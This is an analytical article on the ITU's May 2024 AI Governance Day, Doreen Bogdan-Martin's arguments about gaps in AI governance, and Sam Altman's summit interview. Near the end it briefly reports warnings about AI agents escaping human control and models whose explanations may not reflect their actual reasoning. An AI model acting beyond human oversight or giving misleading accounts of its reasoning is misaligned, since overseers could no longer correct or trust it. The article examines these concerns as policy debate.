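# Doreen Bogdan-Martin and AI Governance Day at the 2024 AI for Good summit

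## The May 2024 summit and its first AI Governance Day

On 29 May 2024 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, held its first AI Governance Day in Geneva. AI governance includes the laws, technical standards, public institutions and companies' own policies that steer artificial intelligence. The AI for Good Global Summit, a conference on uses of AI that the ITU has convened with other UN agencies since 2017, opened the next day. At the Governance Day, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin argued that most countries had no AI rules and that power over the technology was too concentrated. On 30 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the summit a different view of when and how to regulate AI.

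### The ITU and its Secretary-General

The ITU dates from 1865 and became a UN specialized agency in 1947. In 2024 it had 193 member states, plus more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to its pre-event press release (ITU, 2024). It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, helps poorer countries build networks, and develops technical standards, which are agreed specifications of how a system is built, tested or described. Its member states accept binding treaty rules on radio frequencies but have given it no comparable power over AI. An ITU standard for AI is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. The Secretary-General can convene, coordinate and speak, but cannot license a model, fine a developer or oblige a government to legislate. In her *Welcome address*, Bogdan-Martin (2024) said that the ITU and UNESCO, the UN body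 for education, science and culture, had jointly led the UN's inter-agency group on AI since 2021.

Governments dispute even this role. Resolution 214, which member states adopted in Bucharest in 2022, sets out the ITU's part in AI in connection with telecommunications. Before their next conference, in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed changes that would bar the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, as Anthony Rutkowski reported in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. Kim Eun-ju, who held senior posts at the ITU until 2025, wrote in the Korean article *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합* ("The ITU in the age of war and AI", 2026) that the ITU could either concentrate on telecom standards for AI and on skills in developing countries, or expand into AI policy at large. Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital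 technologies* (2026) lists AI standards, best practices and help for developing countries among the priorities that 179 member states agreed on in Doha, but no regulatory role.

Bogdan-Martin, an American, was elected to lead the ITU in September 2022 with 139 of 172 votes, as the ITU reported at the time. She took office in 2023 and is the first woman in the post. On 12 November 2026 the member states in Doha gave her a second four-year term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Since nobody stood against her, the larger majority is weak evidence of support for her views on AI. The United States, which sponsored her candidacy, also wanted to narrow what her agency may do on AI.

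Bogdan-Martin's reference point for AI is an earlier UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) of the early 2000s, which led to the Internet Governance Forum. In her welcome address she said she had been there when it happened, but she did not say in what capacity. Many people from the WSIS community were in the Geneva audience because a forum marking twenty years of that process ran alongside the AI summit.

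### Why the ITU added a governance day in 2024

In its first years, AI for Good mainly sought and showcased applications of AI that could advance the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN members set for 2030, such as ending poverty and hunger. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, recalled at AI Governance Day that it had started as a "solution summit" and that people had since grown more afraid of AI. Bogdan-Martin had already called for "guardrails" at the 2023 summit, as Robert Trager noted in *AI Governance*, an article written before the event. Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, was to moderate the day. He said its purpose was to move from principles, which he thought were often too abstract to apply, to practice.

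The timing owed much to government action in the preceding months. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, urging member states to develop regulatory and governance frameworks and calling for support for developing countries that struggle to keep up. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but the ITU could cite this one, and Bogdan-Martin said in the press release that it gave AI for Good "greater strength and impetus".

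More binding rules were coming. The European Union's AI Act was about to enter into force, with its duties taking effect in stages over 36 months. Trager also pointed to China's registry of algorithms and the US President's October 2023 executive order on AI. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In the week before the Geneva meeting, South Korea hosted the AI summit in Seoul, the successor to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The Seoul summit ended with the Seoul Declaration.

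The Seoul meeting had brought together a fairly small group of governments, and the ITU planned a wider gathering. In its press release, it said it expected ministers and regulators from more than 70 governments, nearly half of them from developing countries. The ITU's later attendance figures cover the whole three days. Its *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024) reports participants from 147 countries and more than 5,000 people in Geneva, compared with the 2,500 forecast in the press release.

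A meeting in late May could also still feed into two UN efforts. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group advising the UN Secretary-General on international AI governance, was holding its final meeting in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. In September, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN members were due to settle a Global Digital Compact with a part on AI.

### The closed morning

The day took place at Geneva's international conference centre. The morning ran from 9:00 to 13:00 and was open to invited guests and to people who had bought a "Leaders Pass". About 200 came, by the count in the ITU's *AI Governance Day*, the report that the agency published later in 2024. Two weeks earlier the organisers had sent them briefing notes on the three themes of the discussion:

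- what the landscape of AI governance is and how it will evolve
- how to implement AI governance frameworks
- how to ensure inclusion and trust

After Trager's opening and a first speech by Bogdan-Martin, the participants answered an opinion poll. A panel then discussed how to get from principles to implementation. The panellists included Rose Pola Pricemou, a minister from Guinea; Dohyun Kang, South Korea's vice minister of science; Daisy McGregor, a British official for international AI policy; and Lane Dilg, OpenAI's head of strategic partnerships. The others were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the heads of two organisations concerned with the effects of technology, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Carme Artigas, co-chair of the UN advisory body, and Amandeep Singh Gill,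 the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, then reported on the body's work by live link from Singapore.

The morning centred on table discussions. The ITU seated the participants at 20 tables of ten, and each table discussed one of the three themes. The plan called for every table to include ministers or regulators, UN staff, and people from industry, universities and civil society, plus an expert adviser and a note-taker. The organisers tried to balance geography and gender, and guests learned their places only on arrival, so delegations could not choose to sit together. Participants wrote on cards whatever they found useful or new, and the ITU worked about 150 of these cards into its report.

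The talks followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for officials to speak freely, but it also limits what outsiders can learn from the result. Suggestions from the tables included a new international agency for AI governance and, by contrast, greater use of existing frameworks for cars, medicines and cybersecurity. The ITU printed both without names or any indication of how many people in the room shared either view, so readers cannot tell a minister's position from a passing thought on a card.

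The opinion poll could have filled part of that gap. Participants marked how far they agreed with ten statements, five on AI in general and five on AI governance, at the start of the morning and again at the end. The agenda explained the repetition with the question "Did opinions change?" The ITU published the answers only as charts, with no discussion of whether opinions had changed. The two sets of charts use different scales, one from 1 to 5 and the other from 0 to 5. The voters were invited guests and pass holders, so any shift would describe only the people in the room.

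### The public afternoon

At 14:00 the doors opened to the public and a live stream began. Bogdan-Martin spoke for ten minutes, and eight sessions followed.

| Start | Subject | On stage |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | Findings from the morning | Ministers from Namibia, Colombia and Bangladesh |
| 14:30 | Major governance processes around the world | Council of Europe, European Commission, United States, China, Japan, South Korea |
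| 15:15 | Use of the UN system | Heads of the ILO, FAO, WIPO and UN University, with Bogdan-Martin for the ITU |
| 16:00 | How governments can weigh rewards and risks | Namibia, Uruguay, India |
| 16:30 | AI safety and risk | Researchers and company executives, among them Russell, Chowdhury and Dilg |
| 17:00 | Open-source and proprietary language models | Linux Foundation, Google, Meta, Wikimedia Foundation, Future of Life Institute |
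| 17:45 | Standards as a tool of implementation | ITU, ISO, IEC |
| 18:15 | Ways forward | UNESCO and ITU |

Of the UN bodies in the 15:15 session, the ILO deals with labour, the FAO with food and farming, and WIPO with patents, copyright and other intellectual property. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) coordinate with the ITU through the World Standards Cooperation.

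The 14:30 session came closest to a meeting of the main rule-makers. Alan Davidson, who headed the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, shared the stage with Shan Zhongde, China's vice minister of industry and information technology. Hiroshi Yoshida, a Japanese vice-minister, represented the country behind the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Kang, who had just come from the Seoul summit, spoke for South Korea. The European speakers were Juha Heikkilä, the European Commission's adviser for AI, and Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the Council of Europe's committee on AI. These senior officials described processes that their own institutions ran. The six speakers and a moderator had 45 minutes, which left little time to negotiate, and negotiation was not on the programme.

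Companies, researchers and civil society groups supplied most of the speakers in two of the eight sessions, which took up 75 of the afternoon's 240 scheduled minutes. The ITU calls this mix of governments and other groups "multi-stakeholder". OpenAI's Dilg sat on one panel in the morning and another in the afternoon, a day before Altman appeared by video.

### What the day produced

The participants adopted no binding text, and the ITU had not sought one. The ITU's *AI Governance Day* news article, in its account of the close, lists what participants said they wanted, such as international standards and compatible regulatory approaches. Lamanauskas told them that it was important "not to wait for treaties".

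The tangible product was the report, which combines the briefing notes, the cards and summaries of the panels. In *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance*, Reinhard Scholl presented it as a resource for people developing AI governance strategies, though he was the summit's programme chair, so this is the organiser's own assessment. The most useful part for an outside reader is probably a list of governance initiatives as of the end of May 2024, compiled by two Oxford researchers, Sam Daws and Marta Ziosi. It has 14 national and 29 multilateral entries, and the ITU's *AI Governance Day* (2024) describes it as indicative rather than complete.

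Most of the national entries are strategies, policies or guidelines. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI are the clearest example of obligations on companies, and Brazil's bill was still before its parliament. The multilateral list includes the EU AI Act alongside declarations, study groups and a Security Council debate, and AI Governance Day itself is one of its 29 entries. The list therefore shows how many organisations had taken up the subject by mid-2024, but it is a poor guide to how much law was in force.

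Some results that people may associate with the Governance Day came from the summit that followed. At the summit, the ITU, ISO and IEC announced joint work on standards for AI watermarking (marking AI-made content so that software can recognise it), for proving where images and recordings come from, and for detecting deepfakes. The ITU also launched the AI for Good Impact Initiative, a programme to fund and spread AI projects, with just over 2 million US dollars in commitments. In *Closing remarks*, her speech at the end of the summit, Bogdan-Martin (2024) counted both among the actions of the three days, and she put first the "equal seat at the table" that developing countries had received at the summit and at the Governance Day. Namibia, Bangladesh, Colombia and Guinea all had ministers on stage, which supports her claim as far as attendance goes. Nothing the participants agreed that day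 addressed whether taking part in Geneva gives a country any influence over rules that others write in Brussels, Beijing or Washington.

Scholl announced that the ITU would again devote a day to AI governance at its next summit, in July 2025.

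## Bogdan-Martin's view: the gaps in AI governance and how to fill them

Bogdan-Martin made her case in five speeches between 17 April and 31 May 2024: one to journalists online, two at AI Governance Day, and one each at the opening and close of the summit. Across the speeches, which overlap a good deal, she argued that governments can begin to govern AI before they understand it, that most had not begun, and that the ITU and its partners could help with standards, values and skills.

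### Beginning without full knowledge

In her afternoon speech on 29 May, Bogdan-Martin described the "conundrum" of how to govern technologies whose full potential nobody yet knows. She said there was no single answer, but offered a precedent. Twenty years earlier, the internet had met with a similar mix of shock, awe and scepticism, and the people at the World Summit on the Information Society went ahead even though they lacked the vocabulary for what they were dealing with. According to the ITU's text of the speech, she concluded that people can take steps towards governance while "building the plane as we fly it", as long as they keep comparing experiences and revising what they do.

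The comparison supports, well enough, the modest claim that uncertainty is no reason to wait. Both technologies cross borders and have many uses, and in both cases people could discuss who would benefit long before anyone knew what the technology would become. A government doesn't need to predict what AI will be like in 2040 to decide whether a public hospital may buy a diagnostic system without testing it.

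The comparison is weaker on timing. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) herself said that WSIS came a decade after the internet began to reach homes and businesses in the early 1990s, whereas the UN had needed only three years after generative AI went mainstream. The WSIS delegates could therefore draw on ten years of ordinary use, while ChatGPT was eighteen months old when she spoke in May 2024.

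WSIS produced the Internet Governance Forum, a place for discussion that cannot bind anyone. The precedent suggests that states can start talking about a technology they do not understand, but it offers little evidence on whether they can restrain the companies that build it. Internet operators also had their own reason to agree on shared protocols, since their networks could not connect without them, whereas a developer can train and sell a powerful AI model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Bogdan-Martin's own account of the precedent was mixed too, since she told the audience that the world was "still grappling" with the questions of twenty years before.

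She still makes the comparison. In April 2026, she told a UN commission that the WSIS principles suited technologies people were only beginning to understand (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development*). She gave the six billion people now online as the best single measure of the WSIS promise at work. It is hard to know how much of the growth in internet use WSIS caused, since telecom companies had commercial reasons to build networks anyway.

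### The gaps she named

At the online press briefing, Bogdan-Martin (2024, *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable*) recalled three possible futures she had described at the 2023 summit. In the first, AI brings better healthcare, enough food and faster climate action. In the second, bias, misinformation and lost jobs outweigh the benefits. In the third, a handful of developed countries with enough computing power lead the research and everyone else falls further behind. Most of the gaps she went on to name in May are part of this third future.

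The first gap was that some countries had no AI rules, and the evidence for this is discussed below. The second was that the rules being written could fragment. In *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, her keynote of 30 May, Bogdan-Martin (2024) said governments had "raced to establish protections" in recent months. She saw common ground in their work on incident reporting, content authentication and access to computing, but warned of fragmentation. Every country that fills the first gap with its own law may widen the second. This probably explains why she put so much weight on international standards, which many different national laws can refer to.

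The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that incompatible rules are the new reality and that the companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future. This may be sound advice for a company with a large legal department, but it is less useful to a start-up with six employees or a government that has to choose whose rules to copy.

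The third gap concerned power. Who can afford the computing resources behind AI applications, she asked on 29 May, and who sits on the teams that design the underlying models? She called the concentration of AI's power in too few hands risky and "ethically precarious", without giving figures. Her April 2026 speech supplied some:

- None of the world's 100 largest high-performance computing clusters is in a developing country.
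- Only 33 countries have the computing capacity to run advanced AI within their borders, and 24 have enough to train it.
- The Global South has half of all internet users and less than a tenth of data centre capacity.
- A single company makes almost every leading AI chip.

The first three figures describe concentration among countries, and only the last describes concentration among companies. The difference matters for policy because if an American company built a large data centre in Nairobi, Kenya would move up in the country figures while the company kept or increased its power. In May 2024 Bogdan-Martin said that the UN must play a key part in distributing power equitably and that this would not happen automatically. She did not say what the UN could do about a company that wanted to keep its advantage.

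The fourth gap was the 2.6 billion people, about a third of humanity, who had no internet connection. In her keynote she described them as excluded from the AI revolution and "without a voice". People who are offline are excluded almost by definition, but "without a voice" is a looser claim, since a person can be online and still have no say in AI policy. The number has since fallen, and in July 2026 she put it at 2.2 billion.

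The last gap was that many governments were absent from the talks where others were shaping the rules. At the end of the summit, Bogdan-Martin (2024) said in *AI for Good Global Summit* that she shared the concerns of ministers who felt their countries were being left out. She gave the better argument for including them a year later, in the speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). She said that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance, and that nobody could expect countries to implement safeguards that they had no role in designing and that did not fit their circumstances. This argument is practical as well as fair, because safeguards do not protect people if officials cannot apply them. A later speaker, in a United Nations transcript, cited a preliminary scientific assessment that puts the number of countries without a meaningful voice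 at 118.

### The 85 per cent figure

Her evidence that most countries had no AI rules came from one ITU survey. On 21 September 2023, Bogdan-Martin sent all member states a letter, *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey* (2023), asking about their AI-related policy and regulatory initiatives and how these fitted their plans for digital transformation. She gave them three weeks to reply. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2024), a paper for the agency's governing council, states that 69 of the 193 member states had replied by 6 May 2024, of which 12 were developed countries and 57 were developing.

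Her description of the survey result varied. In April she told journalists that 15 per cent of *respondents* had an AI policy. On the morning of 29 May, in the text the ITU later printed, she said that about 85 per cent of *responding* member states had no regulations or policies. She also used "responding" in her foreword to the ITU's report on the day. That afternoon, speaking to the public and on the live stream, she applied the 85 per cent figure to "our members". The ITU's summit report repeats this broader version and dates the survey to the beginning of 2024, although her letter shows that it began in September 2023.

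Eighty-five per cent of 69 is about 59 countries, which leaves ten with some kind of AI policy. The survey contains no information about the other 124 member states. If all of them had had AI rules, only 59 of 193 members, or 31 per cent, would have been without. If none had, the share would have been 95 per cent. The same survey result would have supported a much firmer statement if more countries had replied:

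| Replies | Respondents without rules, at 85% | Lowest possible share of all 193 members | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 (actual) | 59 | 31% | 95% |
| 120 | 102 | 53% | 91% |
| 150 | 128 | 66% | 89% |
| 193 | 164 | 85% | 85% |

Her afternoon statement is correct only if about 105 of the 124 countries that did not answer the survey had no rules. That is possible, but the survey cannot confirm it. Her weaker claim, that a majority of members had no rules, is very likely right because it requires only 38 of those 124 countries to have had none.

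If the figure is wrong, it is hard to guess whether it is too high or too low. Twelve developed countries is fewer than half the number of European Union members, so many of the states most likely to have had an AI policy are missing, which would push the figure up. But governments with nothing to report may have ignored the letter, which would push it down.

The survey also measured only whether countries had an AI policy. A country without one may still have laws on privacy, discrimination or product safety that apply to AI systems. In April, Bogdan-Martin had cited a UN study, led by the ITU and UNESCO, that found some 50 existing UN instruments useful for governing AI.

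She repeated the figure in an Agence France-Presse interview that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed in July 2025, saying that 85 per cent of countries did not yet have AI policies or strategies. The survey was then almost two years old, and she had added "strategies" to the claim. The ITU repeated the survey in November 2025, when Bogdan-Martin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Landscape Survey 2025*, asked member states about their policies, infrastructure and training needs, with replies due by 10 January 2026. The results were meant to inform the July 2026 summit. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), dated 30 March, the agency was still analysing them and would publish a report "in due course". It gave no new figure to compare with the old one. The nearest substitute is the assessment cited in the United Nations transcript, which found that fewer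 than a third of developing countries have national AI strategies. That is broadly consistent with her claim, though a strategy is much looser than a regulation.

### Her three remedies

Bogdan-Martin told the afternoon audience that, after listening to the morning's discussions, she believed any effort to govern AI must include three things: technical standards; human rights, inclusion and other UN values; and capacity building, which means giving people and institutions the skills and means to deal with AI. The ITU already worked in all three areas, which helps to explain why the list omits measures the ITU has no authority to impose, such as licences for powerful models or limits on market power.

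Her most concrete case for standards was the watermarking of AI-made content. She said on 31 May that existing techniques did not work across different technologies. If, for example, only a company's own detector could read the hidden mark left by its image generator, a newspaper checking a suspicious picture would need a detector from every company. A common format would solve that problem, at least for companies that chose to use it.

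On the morning of 29 May, Bogdan-Martin called for "actionable, enforceable" technical standards and said that ethical guidelines would be incomplete without them. Yet the slides that ITU (2024) showed its council on 6 June describe the agency's AI standards as voluntary, and by her own account most governments had no AI laws that could make them compulsory. Her first remedy, standards, therefore depends on progress in closing the first gap, the lack of laws, and cannot replace that progress.

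She also told both audiences on 29 May that the ITU had more than 200 AI-related standards, noting each time that this included standards still in development. The agency's report on the day counts just over 100 published and 120 in development, so more than half were unfinished. The standards also vary in their relevance to governance. The ITU's slides list network management, multimedia, energy efficiency, cable networks and security tests among the main areas. Some standards cover how to evaluate AI models and handle data, which bears directly on governance. Others help telecom operators run their networks with AI, and have little to do with who may release a powerful model or who pays when it causes harm.

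By March 2026 the ITU counted over 470 "AI standards and related publications", again including both published work and work in development. Because the newer total also includes related publications, the two totals don't show how much the number of finished standards has grown.

She said less about the second remedy. She wanted policies to reflect diverse perspectives, including those on gender, and to account for the needs of all countries. Standards, which were supposed to put these values into practice, can do so only in part. A standard can specify how to measure whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, but how large a difference is unlawful is a political decision, and UN members with very different ideas of human rights would not all make it the same way.

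Capacity building, the third remedy, was the only one the ITU could pursue without waiting for legislation. In May 2024 Bogdan-Martin spoke mostly about workforces and about joint work with the UN Development Programme in countries with low technological capabilities. A year later she also spoke about the officials who have to assess, buy and deploy AI systems. By October 2025 the ITU had a training course on AI governance in which officials drafted five-year plans for their own governments. The course was first held in Geneva, with participants from 33 countries.

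Some of the money for such work comes from the companies whose power worried Bogdan-Martin. In its May 2024 council paper, the ITU acknowledged that industry sponsors were still the main funders of AI for Good and invited member states to contribute. This funding does not necessarily affect what the courses teach, but it is in tension with her warning about concentrated power, and she did not mention it in these speeches.

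Her list has changed slightly since then, though it has always included standards and skills. In July 2025 it was inclusion, capacity and standards. At a leaders' lunch in New Delhi in February 2026, she reduced it to standards, skills and solutions, with no mention of human rights (Bogdan-Martin, 2026, *India AI Impact Summit*). Her remarks were brief, so the omission may not mean much.

### Regulation and innovation

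Bogdan-Martin did not accept that governments had to choose between AI's benefits and protection from its risks. In her keynote on 30 May, she said this was not "a simple choice" and that the real challenge was to foster responsible AI "without stifling innovation". The afternoon before, she had gone further and asked her audience to see governance as an enabler rather than an inhibitor, an idea she credited to the UN's advisory body.

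The two statements are not quite the same. If governance enables innovation, there is little to balance, but on 30 May she also called the task "a delicate balance to strike", which implies that at least some rules have drawbacks. Both can be true if some rules help innovators and others hold them back. She did not say which rules she had in mind in either case, so it is difficult to use her framing to judge an actual bill.

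She did explain how one kind of rule would help. On 29 May she said that global standards provide certainty in the market and so make innovation easier for large and small companies everywhere, including in developing countries. She left out the intermediate steps, but an example can show them. A small company in Dhaka that sells software for reading X-rays would pay for one accuracy test if hospitals in ten countries accepted the same one, but for ten if each country had its own. A large competitor could more easily afford the ten. This reasoning is sound for agreed specifications, but it does not cover governance in general. A licensing rule or a ban might be good policy, but it would need a justification other than market certainty. A standard adopted too early can also favour the companies whose methods it describes.

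Her second argument was about trust. She told journalists in April that there is no trust without standards, and on the morning of 29 May she added that people without trust would hesitate to use AI. The evidence she cited next does not support this claim very well. A survey by the consultancy BCG had found that consumers in low- and middle-income countries were much more excited about AI than consumers in richer ones. If the countries with the fewest AI rules are also the most enthusiastic, a lack of governance does not seem to have put people off so far. But excitement is not the same as trust, and it may not survive a few bad experiences.

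At the governance day in July 2025, she again called for governance that "drives innovation and builds public trust", and again said the challenge was how to govern AI, not whether to. She repeated that line in her foreword to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Later that month the Trump administration published a plan for sweeping deregulation of AI. Asked about it in the interview that Dawn printed, she said she was "still trying to digest" it, and that the world still had to work out how much or how little regulation it needed. This was a more open position than the one she took on stage. She was also preparing to stand for re-election with the administration's backing, which gave her a reason to be careful.

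By 2026 she had restated her argument about market certainty as a warning, saying in New Delhi that the world risked fragmentation and uncertainty without shared standards. After the July 2026 meetings in Geneva, ITU (2026) published a statement that AI governance, innovation and digital development "are not separate challenges". Like the enabler claim of 2024, this doesn't address what to do when a rule would make AI safer but delay its arrival.

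The larger change in her speeches concerns human control of AI. In May 2024 she said that the genie was out of the bottle, but the dangers she described were mainly deepfakes, disinformation and exclusion. Two years later her keynote centred on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said that agents might soon build other agents with little or no human oversight, and she relayed the warning that the next AI system people build could be the last they are able to control. She did not endorse that warning outright, though she told GZERO Media (2026) the same week that both the warnings about AI and the opportunities were real.

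The possibility of losing control weakens the WSIS comparison more than anything she said in 2024. Developing governance while the technology is already in use is reasonable if people can fix mistakes as they appear, but nobody may be able to fix a loss of control. She again proposed a standard, this time for trusted digital identities, so that a hospital or bank can verify which agent it is dealing with. That would help with fraud and with tracing responsibility, but it would not show whether the agent was doing what its owner wanted.

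## Altman's view in the interview with Nicholas Thompson

Sam Altman spoke to the summit by video late in the afternoon of 30 May 2024. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, interviewed him from the stage in Geneva for about 45 minutes and spent much of that time on OpenAI's troubles.

Altman gave the interview in the same month that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike resigned from the company. They had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI safe once it is more capable than people. According to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline, Leike said OpenAI was letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products", and the company disbanded the team. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who as directors had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and lost their seats when he returned, had just argued in *The Economist* that nobody could trust an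 AI company to govern itself. The actress Scarlett Johansson had complained that a new ChatGPT voice sounded "eerily similar" to hers, although she had refused Altman's request to provide one.

Altman told Thompson that ChatGPT's Sky voice was not Scarlett Johansson's and was not supposed to be. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, had said in a podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman disagreed with "her recollection of events" and said OpenAI had talked a lot with its board about a release plan. Both accounts could be true, because the board could have discussed a plan without being told the launch date. Thompson is chief executive of *The Atlantic*, which had signed a content deal with OpenAI the day before, so soft questions were a risk. He did let the voice question drop, but he was more persistent on safety and on who controls the company.

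The fullest English version of the interview is Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-made transcript with some obvious errors. The Associated Press quotes the same words on the voice, the governance board and Toner. The news site Inquirer.net's article *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024) quotes the same main lines on interpretability.

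### The case against designing rules in advance

Thompson asked which of the regulations under discussion would help society adapt to AI and which would do harm. Altman did not name any. He said that the debate was mostly about near-term matters such as elections, and that this was mostly appropriate. He considered rules for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with human-like abilities in all areas, premature because nobody yet knew how society and the technology would change each other. When Thompson asked whether nuclear weapons regulation or any other existing framework was a useful long-term model, Altman said OpenAI would make a strong recommendation if it had one.

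Altman said that society "does not work on a whiteboard in theory" and that a whole new social contract would be very hard to get right in one go. OpenAI's alternative was iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages, watching how people use them and adjusting both the models and the rules.

This argument is stronger than Altman's commercial interest in AI may make it seem. A law about the long-term effects of AI has to rest on a forecast, and people in the field have made some poor ones. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 because it feared the effect on society. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called that "a misplaced worry" and said it had led the company to iterative deployment. In the interview, Thompson pointed out that Altman had previously suggested AI might widen income gaps, but studies of workplaces such as call centres had found that AI tools helped the lowest-paid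 workers most. Early laws based on either fear might have addressed the wrong problem. Even a perfect forecast of the technology would not be enough, because people change their habits once they have it.

But the method, like Bogdan-Martin's idea of building the plane in flight, works only while people can undo their mistakes. It is little use against a loss of control or a harm that appears only after hospitals and banks depend on the product. OpenAI also chooses what to release, when, and which lessons to draw, so governments get the evidence late and partly through the company.

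At the end, Thompson asked Altman for one message to the people in the room who would regulate AI. Altman told them to consider both the short and the long term, and ended by advising them not to neglect the long term. The next clause is garbled in the transcript. Altman had used the word "asymptote" earlier and had just spoken of a steep trajectory, so the clause is probably a warning against assuming that progress would asymptote, or level off. In the Chinese text published by Tencent Technology (2024), he warns against assuming a sudden intelligence explosion, but the translator seems to have misread his earlier remark about an asymptote in the same way.

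This advice is partly compatible with his claim that long-term rules were premature. A government can prepare before it fixes the rules by funding research, hiring people who understand the models and deciding in advance what evidence would make it act. Altman said that companies, countries and the international community would have to work out structures and policies if improvement stayed steep, but he did not say how a minister could recognise that the time for rules had come. Without such a criterion, regulators who agreed with him could have left the interview with no action to take, and could keep calling rules premature until it was too late.

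### Interpretability and stronger models

Thompson raised the subject of safety by citing a remark Altman had made in 2023 to Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. Altman had said he would worry less about AI if people could understand what happens inside it. Thompson asked whether OpenAI had solved this. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," Altman said, using the term for research that tries to explain how a model produces its outputs. He expected interpretability to become one of several methods used together to make and verify safety claims. Asked about progress, he cited work by Anthropic, a rival company. Anthropic had recently strengthened a feature inside its model Claude that researchers had linked to the Golden Gate Bridge, which led Claude to describe itself as the bridge.

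Thompson asked whether it was an argument "to not keep releasing new, more powerful models" if OpenAI did not understand what was happening. Altman answered that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron, yet people know he can follow rules and can ask him to explain why he thinks something. Altman said the behaviour of AI systems was "extremely well characterized" and that people generally considered the systems safe and robust.

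Altman was right that people can trust something without knowing how it works inside. Patients trust surgeons because of their exams and track records, without knowing how their brains work. But patients also have a lifetime's experience of other people, and a few minutes later Altman said it was a mistake to assume that models think like people and that he preferred to regard them as "an alien intelligence". If that is correct, the comparison with Thompson's brain is much less persuasive. So is a model's explanation of its own answer, because it may not describe what produced the answer.

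Altman also did not address the word "new" in the question. OpenAI had watched hundreds of millions of people use GPT-4, but nobody had used its successor. Altman had just predicted that the next model would be hugely better in some areas and would do things people had not thought possible. One model's good behaviour is weak evidence about another model when the maker expects to be surprised by the new one's abilities. This does not prove that OpenAI should have stopped releasing models, but it does mean that the company needed strong evidence for each new one beyond the general reputation of its existing models.

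### A dollar for safety for every dollar on capability

Thompson then asked Altman about a proposal that Tristan Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, had made on the same stage that morning. As Thompson described it, for every million dollars a company spends on making its models more powerful, it should spend a million on safety. *Tristan Harris at the AI for Good Global Summit*, Omoro's account of the talk for the ITU, omits the proposal but includes one of Harris's reasons for it, a 30-to-1 gap between the people publishing on AI capabilities and those publishing on safety. In DLD News' *Why Tristan Harris fears a race to recklessness in artificial intelligence*, Harris put the spending gap at a thousand to one. At that ratio, a company with a budget of $1,001 million would spend $1 million on safety. Under the proposal, it would spend $500.5 million on safety and cut its capability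 funding by about half.

Altman thought people were too quick to sort the work into capabilities and safety. Users want a model to complete the task without doing harm along the way, and he said much of the work on GPT-4 served both aims. He compared it to designing an aeroplane, which should get passengers to their destination and not crash. Some design work is clearly for speed or clearly for safety, but most of it goes into one integrated system. He admitted that aeroplanes were a bad recent example, since a panel had blown off a Boeing jet in flight that January.

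Altman identified a real weakness in the proposal. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and less dangerous, so a company could meet Harris's target largely by relabelling its existing work as safety work. Spending is also a poor measure of results, because a laboratory can waste its safety budget.

Some work can still be identified as safety work even if the boundary is blurred, and Altman conceded that some aircraft work falls clearly on one side. Checking whether a model helps people make weapons is safety work by any definition, and until that month OpenAI had a whole team called Superalignment. Aviation authorities also have to certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, so manufacturers do not decide alone that it is fit to fly. Altman did not mention this part of the analogy, which makes it a rather good argument for independent testing as well as a decent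 one against a spending ratio.

Continuing the aeroplane metaphor, Thompson said that everybody in the room was on Altman's plane and asked him to convince them that the wing would not fall off now that Sutskever and Leike had left. Altman pointed to OpenAI's actions, including its released models, alignment research, monitoring and recent work against covert influence operations. He said that the Superalignment staff would now sit closer to the teams doing the research, which he called a very positive development. His answer covered models already in use, but the Superalignment team had worked on systems that did not yet exist, and OpenAI had no record to show on those.

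### Who decides

Thompson read out a passage from a *New Yorker* interview Altman had given eight years earlier, leaving out a swear word. In it, Altman said that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Otherwise, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Altman replied that he still believed something like that would be good, but that he probably shouldn't say much more. When Thompson asked him to say a little more, Altman said, "I will pass."

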